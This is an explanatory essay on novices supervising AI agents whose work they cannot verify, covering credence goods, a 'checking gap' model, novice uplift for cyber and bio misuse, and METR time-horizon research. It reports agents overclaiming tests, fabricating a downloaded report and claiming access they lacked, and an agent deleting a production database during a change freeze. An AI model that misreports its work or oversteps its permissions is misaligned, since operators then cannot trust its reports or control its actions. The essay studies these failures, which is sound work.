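# Novices supervising unreliable AI agents they cannot check

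## What it means to direct an AI agent whose work you cannot check

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a web browser or files. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent can write a program, run it, read the error message, change the program and try again, for hours if necessary, with nobody watching. The operator is the person who sets the task and receives the report at the end. Some operators could have done the work themselves and only want it done sooner, but a novice could not have done it and cannot judge by inspection whether the agent did it well.

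Agents make mistakes, and novices have trouble noticing them. This is a nuisance for people doing honest work, but it might also provide some protection against misuse, since a would-be criminal who cannot tell good work from bad may end up with something useless. People disagree about how strong this protection is and how long it will last as agents improve.

A harmless example is a potter who cannot program and wants to sell mugs online. She asks an agent to build a shop from the price list in her spreadsheet, set up card payments and back up the orders every night. Two hours later, the agent reports that the shop is live, it has tested the checkout and the backups are running. She opens the site, which looks lovely and shows all the mugs.

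### What is wrong with the shop

Her spreadsheet lists prices with sales tax included. Early in the job, the agent treated them as prices before tax, and everything it built afterwards depends on that mistake. The checkout adds the tax a second time, and the invoices and the file for her accountant repeat the inflated total. Nothing crashed because each later step was correct given the one before it. Long tasks give an agent many chances to make this kind of error. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, reported that leading systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows.

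The agent started a trial payment to test the checkout, but the payment company's test server did not respond, and the agent moved on to the next item without completing the test. Its final report still lists the checkout as tested. This is overclaiming, which means reporting work that the agent's own record shows it did not do. If the checkout does not work, the report that the shop is finished is also a false success, which means a claim of completion that the actual state of the world contradicts.

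The agent also wrote and scheduled a backup script, but the script lacks permission to write to the storage folder. Every night it stops immediately and adds a line to a log that the potter does not know exists. The shop works as it would with good backups until the disk fails. A silent failure like this can do damage even if the agent says nothing false. If the agent had reported only that it had scheduled the backups, the report would have been true, but she would have been no better off.

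### What the operator sees

Most of the signs that could have warned her are in the record of the agent's steps. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that users often see only the final report. In its leading example, a user asks an agent to download a World Health Organization report on malaria. The download tool is broken, so the agent writes its own document, saves it as a local file and reports that the download succeeded.

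They call this upward deception, because it runs from a subordinate to a superior, and they give it a formal definition. Let Φ measure how successful something appears as an attempt at a goal g. Deception occurs when

Φ(final report, g) > Φ(record of steps, g).

The inequality does not depend on what the model intends, although the informal definition refers to concealing a failure. The potter can't tell whether the inequality holds because she has only the left-hand side.

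Products differ in how much of the record they show users. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) reviews 102 commercial agent products and contrasts two that build software. Cursor, which software engineers use, gives most of the screen to the code. Lovable, a website builder for people who do not program, gives most of it to a preview of the site. A preview is a visible outcome, a result that shows success or failure to someone with no expertise. A user could see from it that a mug was missing, but could not use it to check the backups. The researchers also watched 31 people use two commercial agents, and one recurring problem was that the agents presumed trust without having established any credibility.

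In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 documented incidents and concluded that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends heavily on how much the agent does between moments of human involvement, and not only on the model. In one case, from July 2025, the company Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's production database during a freeze on changes. The agent reported the deletion accurately, but only after it was complete. Requiring the agent to ask permission at each step might have saved the database, because the founder could have refused. The potter would gain less from this requirement because she cannot read the commands she would be approving.

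### Telling someone how, and doing it for them

Uplift is the gain in what a person can achieve with AI over what they could achieve with other resources, such as the internet, so it depends on the alternative as much as on the AI. The potter could have rented a ready-made shop from a hosting company, quite possibly with working backups, and compared with that, her agent may have given her no uplift. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company assesses severe risks, defines uplift for biological and chemical weapons as what a model adds for a novice who already has unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

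AI can help people by giving instructions or by doing the work, and the difference is large for a novice. If a chatbot had told the potter how to build the shop, she would have had to type the commands herself. She would probably have given up at the third error message, but she would have seen the errors. An agent removes that barrier, but it also handles the errors, or fails to, out of her sight.

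OpenAI's risk tiers for biological and chemical threats roughly follow this distinction. The lowest tier includes a model that offers general information an expert must interpret before anyone can act on it. The middle tier covers help to novices that resembles direct contact with a specialist. The highest includes a model connected to tools and equipment that completes the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat "without human intervention". People can already delegate much of the work when every step happens on a computer. Laboratory work still requires physical handling, so unless the laboratory is automated, an AI model mostly gives instructions for a person to carry out.

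### Why doing and checking come apart

Economists have studied the potter's position for half a century, though with mechanics rather than AI agents. They sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) give petrol, clothes and wine as examples. Drivers know what petrol is before they buy it, shoppers can inspect clothes in the store, and drinkers learn a wine's quality after opening it. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) added the credence good, a good or service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after buying it, with repairs as a typical example.

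The potter's shop includes nearly everything on the list. She can inspect the look of the site before she accepts it, but she will learn whether the checkout works from her first customers, and she has to trust that the backups work, perhaps for years. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, describe a similar problem in which a mechanic replaces only the gasket in a car's broken cooler, which holds for some days and then leaks again. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, extend the idea to AI services, where a program may fail only in rare cases and a user may never find out whether an answer was right. People seem to learn from finding out the right answer. In a study by Biermann, Horton and Walter (2025), *Advised by an Algorithm*, people estimated the number of dots in a picture with help from a faulty algorithm. Seeing the right answer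 afterwards improved their performance, but an explanation of the algorithm did not.

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) points out that a customer who can diagnose the fault may face no credence-good problem. It mentions a Swiss study in which the average person's chance of undergoing one of seven major operations was a third higher than that of a physician or a member of a physician's family. The comparison is not clean, since doctors' families may differ from other people in health or in their willingness to have surgery. Still, the family members are interesting because they presumably had no medical training but could ask someone who did.

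Checking work is a separate skill from doing it, and sometimes a smaller one. The potter would not need to program to find the dead backup, but she would need to know that a backup can't be trusted until someone has restored something from it. Then she could ask the agent to restore last Tuesday's orders to an empty copy of the shop and look for them there herself, but she doesn't know to ask. Looking for the orders herself would be an external check, which is a test whose result does not depend on an AI's judgement.

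Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe the same separation in terms of two costs. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience, which grow slowly if at all. Where work is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, they expect firms to use it unverified because doing so is profitable, and they expect merely plausible output to spread. They note that the first popular AI products produced output that a person can judge in seconds, such as chat and images. Their argument depends largely on the assumption that checking will remain tied to human time. A self-check, in which the agent or another AI working with it looks for errors before reporting, would reduce the human time needed. Catalini and colleagues doubt that it would do so safely, since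 one AI may miss the same errors as another.

### Where the mechanic is a bad model

A dishonest mechanic can make money by doing too little, doing too much, or charging for work he did not do. An AI agent does not profit from cheating in this way, so the economists' account of why experts cheat does not carry over. Guo and colleagues suggest that developers optimise agents to give helpful, complete-looking answers, and that benchmarks and users' instructions often reward finishing a task more than admitting that it failed. Such training could lead to similar behaviour by favouring work that looks done. This explanation is plausible, but their experiments measure the behaviour and do not isolate its cause.

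The mechanic in these models is also competent. Dulleck and Kerschbamer deliberately set aside differences in experts' ability, so the only question is whether the expert will do the right repair. The potter has to worry about whether her agent is able to do the task correctly.

The usual remedies also don't transfer well. In the economists' model, customers are protected if they can verify which service they got or if the seller is liable for a bad result. Car owners, for example, are often told to ask the mechanic to put the old part in the trunk, so they can see that it was replaced. The closest equivalent for an agent is the record of its steps, which the potter cannot read. She could at least hire a programmer for an afternoon, but an operator planning a crime would have to show the plan to a stranger to get the same help, and could hardly sue over faulty work.

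### Why risk assessors care about novices

A threat model describes who might cause a harm and how, and many depend on whether someone with little skill could now do what used to take an expert. The first capability threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers AI systems that could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential and to use them. OpenAI defines its middle tier by much the same kind of person. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

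Whether someone is a novice depends on the person and the task, and it is a matter of degree. The novices in these policies know more about their tasks than the potter knows about her servers. A biology graduate, for example, will catch some bad advice about biology.

The thresholds also cover checking, though not prominently. OpenAI's middle tier includes, as an example, information that enables successful troubleshooting, which begins when somebody notices that something has gone wrong. For novel weapons, Anthropic counts verification and validation as part of the work that a team would otherwise need to recruit a world-leading specialist to do.

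### The checking gap

If a programmer and the potter give the same agent the same task, the programmer will end up with a working shop more often. We use "checking gap" to mean the difference in success between an operator who can judge the work and one who cannot, when both use the same agent.

A simple model shows what it depends on. Let p be the chance that the agent gets the job right unaided, d the share of failed jobs that the operator recognises as failed, and r the chance that the agent then fixes a failure the operator has recognised. The operator ends up with a working result with probability

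p + (1 − p) × d × r.

If the two operators differ only in d, the checking gap is

(1 − p) × r × (d of the programmer − d of the potter).

Some invented numbers help. Let the agent succeed 60% of the time and fix three in four of the failures that an operator points out. A programmer who recognises 80% of failures finishes with a working shop 84% of the time. A potter who recognises 10% finishes with one 63% of the time, so the gap is 21 percentage points. Now let the agent succeed 95% of the time. The gap falls below 3 points, though the potter has learned nothing. It also vanishes, however bad the agent, if every failure is visible to everyone. And it can shrink for a worse reason: if the remaining failures become so subtle that the programmer misses them too. (Real programmers also give better instructions for repairs, which would widen the gap.)

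The checking gap and uplift can both be large. If the potter could not have built any shop without AI, a 63% chance of a working one is a large gain, even though the programmer's chance is 21 points higher. Anyone assessing whether novices are dangerous needs to consider both the gap and the uplift.

The gap need not grow smoothly as skill declines. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a rational worker who chooses whether to delegate a task to AI and how much effort to spend verifying the result. The model has tipping points at which an arbitrarily small difference in the ability to verify leads to sharply different behaviour. Workers who can verify reliably do better work with AI. Others, though still rational, delegate too much, check less and produce worse work by their institution's standards, even where AI raises the basic rate of success. The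 potter has no employer, but the same reasoning may apply to her. If a day spent checking the agent's work would tell her almost nothing, it makes sense for her to spend the day making mugs.

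## Three views on whether unreliability limits what novices can do

A criminal who cannot program would be in much the same position as the potter. He could give an agent the job but could not check the result himself. Some security researchers think such people usually end up with something that barely works. Others think agents are now good enough that the operator's ignorance hardly matters. Both may be right about different tasks, since some failures are obvious and the task is easy to retry, while others stay hidden or use up the only chance.

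### Unreliability is a real limit

On this view, someone has to tell an agent's real results from the ones that only look real. Novices lack the knowledge to do that, so AI amplifies people's existing skill more than it replaces it.

Talos, the threat research group at the networking company Cisco, came to this conclusion in August 2026 after examining logs that hackers and fraudsters left while using AI tools. It found that an actor's skill "largely determines how effectively AI can be leveraged". Unskilled people could build malicious projects that technically worked, but these did little, and their makers could hardly improve them. Skilled people built things that Talos had not thought possible.

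The logs are good evidence of how people work with AI, but weaker evidence that skill causes the difference in results. Talos judged skill largely from the same logs that showed the results, so some people may have looked less skilled because their projects went badly. The skill explanation also doesn't fit one case well, in which a bulk emailer with limited programming ability noticed that the AI's delivery figures were implausible and sent it back to find the fault. But he knew the email business, which may have been the knowledge he needed.

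*From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, discusses a 2025 espionage campaign in which a state-backed group had an agent do most of the hacking. The agent regularly claimed access it did not have, so people had to step in and check. Irregular says this work is, "for now", one of the "practical barriers to completely hands-off autonomous operations". The spies were able to do this checking, but a novice given the same output would have had no way to tell which claims were false.

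The *International AI Safety Report 2026* made a similar argument about hacking. According to TechInformed, it said fully autonomous attacks remained limited because AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without humans. Agents lost track of what they had already done and needed a person to step in after simple errors. A novice can also step in, but may not know what to tell the agent.

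Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write in *New Paper* that an agent would need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy to do high-stakes work without anyone having to intervene. They doubt that agents built on language models are on track to get there. They expect each tenfold cut in the failure rate to be about as hard as the one before, so going from 99% to 99.9% would take about as much effort as going from 90% to 99%. An agent at 90% would need two such cuts to reach the bottom of their range and four to reach the top.

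They also explain how they could be wrong. They found that reliability is improving more slowly than accuracy, but extending their measurements in a straight line would put reliability at 100% in three years. They reject that extrapolation but concede that future results will settle the question.

Rabanser and colleagues write about companies that want to put agents to work, and their standard does not easily apply to crime. A company that runs an industrial plant cannot accept one failure in a hundred, but a fraudster who sends the same message to ten thousand people can still make money if ninety-nine in a hundred fail. The numbers from Rabanser and colleagues are a better guide to crimes that allow only one attempt.

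Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) has the largest body of data on the value of an operator's knowledge. It analyses about 400,000 sessions of ordinary work with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. An AI model read each transcript and rated how much the user seemed to know about the task. Novices' sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions without any code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

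These figures probably exaggerate the difference. Verified success requires evidence such as passing tests, saved work or the user's explicit confirmation, and novices may leave less of it even when the result is fine. When at least partial success is counted, the figures are 77% for novices and 91–92% for the rest. The expertise ratings also depend partly on what users asked the agent to verify and on who corrected whom, so Anthropic's definition of expertise already includes the ability to check.

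Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, and it came from knowing the subject, whether or not the person could program. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, compared with about 26% for people in other jobs. An accountant who has never used Python but knows which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert at that task. These results support the idea that knowledge matters, but they also suggest that a modest amount of subject knowledge provides much of the benefit.

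### The limit has largely gone

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) state the opposite view most strongly in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, published by RAND, an American policy research institute. They gave Claude Code a set of hacking challenges that people had mostly failed to solve with the help of 2025 chatbots. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. They conclude that anyone who can install the agent can now carry out such tasks, and that unskilled people will be able to break into many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". They add that installation is also getting easier, partly because chatbots can help with it.

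An agent carries out the steps that a chatbot's user could get wrong. If it also detects its own failures, it does not matter whether the novice could have. In the RAND tests, the human mostly dealt with processes that had hung. A novice who lets the agent work may therefore do nearly as well as an expert who does the same.

The last clause needs qualifying, because an expert could also take part. Sperisen and colleagues show that the agent can succeed at these challenges without expert help, but they do not compare it with the same agent under expert direction, so their tests do not measure the checking gap. Where the agent nearly always succeeds, though, the gap must be small.

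Skill at using AI may make up for some people's lack of hacking skill. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that participants who knew little about cybersecurity but a lot about AI achieved competitive scores, while those with moderate knowledge of cybersecurity and little experience of AI solved few challenges. This only partly supports the view that novices have caught up, because the successful participants were novices in cybersecurity but not in AI. It does weaken the assumption that the skill an operator needs is hacking.

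Others make the case about future systems. In *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, Ee, Rosen and colleagues consider agents that could run whole hacking campaigns at the level of today's top criminal groups. They expect such agents to make sophisticated operations easier and to spread the capability to criminals and poorer states. This is almost true by definition, since an agent that needs no meaningful human direction doesn't need a skilled human. It is still unclear how close present agents are to this, and on which tasks.

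### It depends on whether failure shows and another try is cheap

RAND used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the organisers hide a piece of text in a vulnerable system and whoever finds it has solved the challenge. Neither the agent nor the operator needs any judgement to know whether they have found the text, and if they haven't, they can try again without penalty.

This suggests a third position, on which unreliability protects against some kinds of misuse and hardly at all against others. It is less a thesis with a champion than an inference from remarks that people make while arguing about something else. The arithmetic behind it is simple, though. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent. An operator who can recognise success and can afford n attempts succeeds with probability

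1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 30% chance of success (p), ten attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. But an operator who cannot tell success from failure has to choose blindly among the ten results, of which about three are good, so his chance of choosing a good one is still 30%.

Attempts may also be costly. Let q be the chance that a failed attempt ends the whole enterprise, perhaps because it alerts the victim or uses up the supplies. An operator who recognises success and keeps trying until he succeeds or has to stop will succeed with probability

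p / (p + (1 − p) × q).

With p still at 30%, this comes to 81% if one failure in ten is fatal and 46% if half are. So the same mediocre agent could be nearly sufficient for one crime but more likely to fail than succeed at another. Both conditions matter, because the potter could ask for a new backup script ten times without penalty and still never learn whether any of them worked.

Treating repeated attempts as independent is a strong assumption, since an agent that has misunderstood the task may fail in the same way every time. But Rabanser and colleagues found that agents which can solve a task often fail when they repeat it under identical conditions. This inconsistency makes another attempt worthwhile for someone who can recognise success, though a company would call it a defect.

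Several authors make claims that support parts of this position, but none of them argues for the whole. Sperisen and colleagues say that future tests must include active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, which would mean testing agents where failure has consequences. They want the tests to be realistic, and they don't say that defenders would restore the novice's disadvantage. Rabanser and colleagues allow a "discount" on reliability for tools whose output someone reviews, and they distinguish mistakes that people can fix from catastrophic ones. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above its predecessor "on verifiable tasks". That finding concerns one model's ability to do AI research, and METR draws no conclusion from it about novices.

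The weak point of this position is that tasks do not divide neatly into those where failure shows and those where it doesn't. The failure of the potter's backup was hidden only until somebody tried to restore an order from it. If an agent devises and runs such tests itself, it can expose hidden failures and shrink the protected category. People may also sort the tasks afterwards, counting whatever novices managed to do as easy to check. The position is useful only if its proponents specify in advance which crimes are hard to verify or expensive to retry.

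Biological weapons are the usual example of a task where an agent's unreliability might limit a novice. Anthropic describes the processes it evaluates as prone to failure and full of bottlenecks, and much of the work takes place in a laboratory, where the agent cannot simply run it again. This may be why errors in AI-assisted plans count for so much in assessments of biological risk.

### Errors as evidence of safety

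In April 2026, Anthropic assessed its model Claude Mythos Preview partly through a trial in which participants used AI to write virology protocols and graders counted the critical failures in them. *Section 2*, an online summary of the assessment, gives an average of 4.3 critical failures for participants with the new model, compared with 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Claude Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. The estimated risk is lower when more errors remain, on the reasoning that a plan full of critical failures will not work and that people who could not avoid the errors with AI's help probably could not find them either.

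A small drop in the average number of critical failures can make a flawless protocol much more likely. Suppose that one critical failure is enough to ruin a protocol and that failures occur independently and at random. If the average number is m, the chance of a protocol with none is e⁻ᵐ, which is about 0.14% for an average of 6.6 and about 1.4% for 4.3. Reducing the average by a third therefore makes a flawless protocol ten times as likely. Real participants differ in ability, so the best would do better than this calculation implies. The best plan in the group may matter more than the average one when assessing catastrophic risk.

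By September, Anthropic was giving more weight to the kind of error than to the number of errors. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the model, concludes that the model could not take the place of a world-leading specialist in developing novel weapons, partly because it tends to make "mistakes that require significant expertise to catch". This is the argument from unreliability, which treats the errors as a safeguard because the people who need the model's help would miss them.

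The evidence came partly from experts who tried to develop dangerous scenarios with the model and scored the results. Their feasibility scale runs from 0, for fundamental errors across multiple steps, to 3, for a plan that a motivated expert could carry out without significant changes, so even the top score is defined by what an expert could do. The experts rated most of the scenarios they had guided as feasible. When a group of Anthropic's science fellows tried something similar, their plans were rated only marginally feasible, with significant gaps. Anthropic also observed that users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward.

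That looks like a gap in the ability to check, although the groups were small and may have differed in other ways too. Two of the chemists grading the model rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, but a third gave it zero.

Another exercise in the same system card suggests the opposite. Five biologists with doctorates were each paired with a specialist in using AI, and each team designed a strategy to protect crops against an engineered disease. Two of the teams included an expert on plant disease. Those teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their submissions from the others, and the best team without an expert beat one of the teams with one. The experts were still better at spotting small technical problems that the model had not flagged. The exercise shows how much AI can help a competent biologist in a neighbouring field, but it included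 no novices, so it leaves open how much AI can help someone with no training.

### Does the evidence expire?

An error count describes one model used by one group of people, and the next model may not make the same errors. The hacking studies show how quickly such evidence can go out of date. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), commissioned by the UK AI Security Institute, appeared on 28 May. Its participants had worked with chatbots from August 2025 and gained no statistically significant uplift. Four weeks later, Sperisen and colleagues reported that agents could solve the same challenges almost unaided. RAND's finding was correct about the chatbots, but it was already a poor guide to what a novice could do when it was published.

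Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each new system card at length, makes the objection about biology. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he agrees with Anthropic that its November model does not cross the threshold for novel weapons, but complains that the company has not made clear what score would have crossed it. He expects someone will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, and he is not convinced that this method will catch the change in advance.

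The results he quotes show why the judgement is difficult. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the previous model. It is hard to say how long the labour saved can keep growing without people reaching a workable plan.

One reply is that the weaknesses have so far persisted from one model to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no improvement on several of the failings that had counted against Mythos 5.1, and the November card still describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". This is some evidence that judgement improves more slowly than other abilities. But all three releases came within one autumn, too short a period to establish much of a trend.

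A better reply is that Anthropic no longer relies on errors to protect against novices. The company says it is hard to be sure whether a model has crossed the threshold for helping novices with known weapons. It treats its recent models as if they had, and applies protections such as automatic filters and restricted access. The argument from errors still matters for novel weapons, where the assumed user is a capable team that lacks one rare specialist. Anthropic also added restrictions on biology research for that case, even though it judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold. These safeguards would remain in place if the evidence became outdated without anyone noticing, though whether they would work is a separate question from whether the agent is reliable.

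### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about four factual questions, each relevant to a term in the formula for the operator's chance of success, p + (1 − p) × d × r.

How fast errors add up determines p, the chance that the agent gets the whole job right unaided. If small errors accumulate over a long task, as Rabanser and colleagues' demand for several nines of reliability suggests, then success on hour-long challenges is weak evidence that an agent can complete a campaign that lasts for weeks. But if agents repair most of their errors along the way, the length of a campaign is a much weaker defence.

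The argument that novices face a real limit depends heavily on agents continuing to overstate their results, as they did in the espionage campaign. When an agent admits failure, it raises d, the share of failures that the operator recognises, without teaching the operator anything. If the potter's agent had admitted that the checkout test did not run, she could have asked it to run the test again, so the admission would have helped her as much as it would have helped a programmer.

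Novices may be able to see failures that the agent does not report in some tasks but not in others, so it matters whether the tasks that worry risk assessors have visible outcomes. A novice who can recognise a working result may need only patience and an easy way to try again. But knowing that something has failed is not enough if he cannot get the agent to fix it, and r measures whether he can.

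The claim that the limit has largely gone depends most on whether agents can catch their own errors. A dependable self-check would raise p, because the agent would repair many failures before reporting, and the operator's ability to notice them would matter less. But a self-check that misses the agent's original errors could make the novice's position worse, since he would receive the same wrong result with an assurance that the agent had checked it.

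## How errors add up over a long task

The longer a job is, the less likely an agent is to finish it without a mistake. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skill or knowledge needed for single steps. If so, a longer job should have a lower p, the agent's chance of getting the whole job right unaided, even when each step is easy.

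### A chain of steps

Suppose a job has n steps. Each step comes out right with probability s, whatever happened before it, and one wrong step ruins the job. The agent then gets the whole job right with probability

p = sⁿ.

An agent that gets 95% of its steps right succeeds on a 50-step job only about 7.7% of the time. To have a 50% chance of success, it would need to get about 98.6% of steps right, and for a 90% chance, about 99.8%.

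Under this formula, a mediocre agent has little chance of completing a long task, but a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly improve its chances. Someone watching an agent take individual steps might not notice its accuracy rise from 95% to 99%, but its chance of completing the 50-step job would rise from under 8% to about 61%. Once errors are rare, halving the error rate lets an agent take on a job about twice as long with the same chance of success. An argument that novices can't carry out a crime because it takes many steps can therefore go out of date quickly.

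### A constant rate of failure

Real jobs do not come divided into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoided the problem by assuming a constant chance of failure for each minute that a person would need for the work. Success then decays as radioactive material does. If h is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time, its chance of success on a task of length T is

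p = (1/2)^(T/h).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of doing Monday's work correctly has a 25% chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's work correctly.

The formula also gives the length of task an agent can handle at other success rates. For 80% success, the task can be about a third of h, because the chance of completing three such tasks in a row is 0.8³, or about 51%. For 90% success it can be about a seventh of h, and for 99% about a seventieth.

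Ord drew this curve over METR's results for six agents and judged, without a formal statistical comparison, that it fitted about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter. He took the fit as a hint that agents of the time were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes, because an agent that repaired its errors would have done better on long tasks than a constant rate implies.

When the length of task that agents could do was doubling every seven months, Ord calculated that they would reach 99% success on tasks of a given length about four years after reaching 50%. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which would cut the delay to about two years.

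### METR's time horizons

The data behind this work come from METR, which measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the horizon is not how long an agent can work alone, although people often read it that way.

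METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an agent's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the time at which it crosses 80%.

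*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, relays METR's finding that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Ord's formula, which assumes a constant rate of failure, would have put the 80% horizon at about 44 minutes, so GPT-5 was less dependable on short tasks than the formula predicts.

Later models handled much longer tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, using METR's data file, lists a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.4 hours). Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported about 12 hours (interval 5.3 to 66 hours) for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the record would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, she thought her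 forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

The intervals are wide because METR has few tasks that the newest models fail, and it needs such tasks to find the length at which an agent fails half the time. METR (2026) acknowledged this shortage in January, even after enlarging its collection. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities they track are getting harder to measure.

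The human task times used in the measurement are uncertain too, which affects individual horizon estimates more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without treating those times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

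For someone who cannot check the work, an 80% horizon is more informative than a 50% one, and a 99% horizon would be better. But METR (2026) cautions that its 80% figures are not fully independent of its 50% figures, because both come from one curve with only two adjustable numbers. Better results on very hard tasks can tilt the curve and lower the 80% horizon, even if the agent is no worse at easy tasks. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

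### Do failures build up, or are long tasks just harder?

An agent might fail a long task because it made one slip too many, or because the task contained something it could not do. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* develops the second idea. It treats the length of a task as a measure of difficulty, much as a chess rating measures the strength of an opponent. In the simplest version, an agent with a 50% horizon of h completes a task of length T with probability

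h / (h + T).

This agrees with Ord's formula at T = h, but the predicted chance of success falls much more slowly for longer tasks. At ten times the horizon it is about 9%, compared with about 0.1% under a constant failure rate. That difference could matter a great deal for a criminal who needs only one success.

METR's data give the difficulty model some support. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If failure were mostly a matter of random slips, mixed results should have been much more common. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a similar figure for METR's data as a whole: when a model attempted the same task several times, the results were unanimous in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. (An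 agent that always fails a task will not be rescued by repeated tries.)

The time a task takes a human is also an imperfect measure of how many chances an agent has to fail. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with human time. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

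Ord has since given up the constant rate. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a newer analysis in which agents become less likely to fail the further they get. It adds an exponent k to the formula:

p = (1/2)^((T/h)^k).

When k = 1, the failure rate is constant. When k is below 1, the rate falls during the task. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. For a given horizon, a falling rate makes success more likely on tasks longer than the horizon, but less likely on shorter tasks because more of the failures come early.

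For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the two versions predict very different lengths of task at high success rates:

| Success rate wanted | Constant rate of failure (k = 1) | Falling rate of failure (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |

The 37-second figure is at best a rough estimate, because METR's data provide little evidence about success rates that high. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". He notes that METR's curve fits slightly better than the one with the falling rate, but gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. Extending a curve from an agent's 50% horizon will not show what the agent can do almost without fail.

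Zhao disputes the falling rate on different grounds. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. Across all tasks, 25.5% of attempts fail in the first hour. Only about 17% of the remaining attempts fail in the second hour, because half of the hard ones have already failed and those left are mostly easy. The failure rate seems to fall, although it stays constant for each task. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves that it cannot be ruled out from curves like METR's, which are compatible even with a failure rate that rises during each task.

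### Do later steps get harder?

Zhao then tested this directly by giving models the same steps in a shorter and a longer task. At each step, the model multiplied the previous result by one listed number and added another. The shorter task had 24 steps, and the longer one had 48, starting with the same 24. If length matters only because it adds more steps, the model should do equally well on those 24 steps in both tasks.

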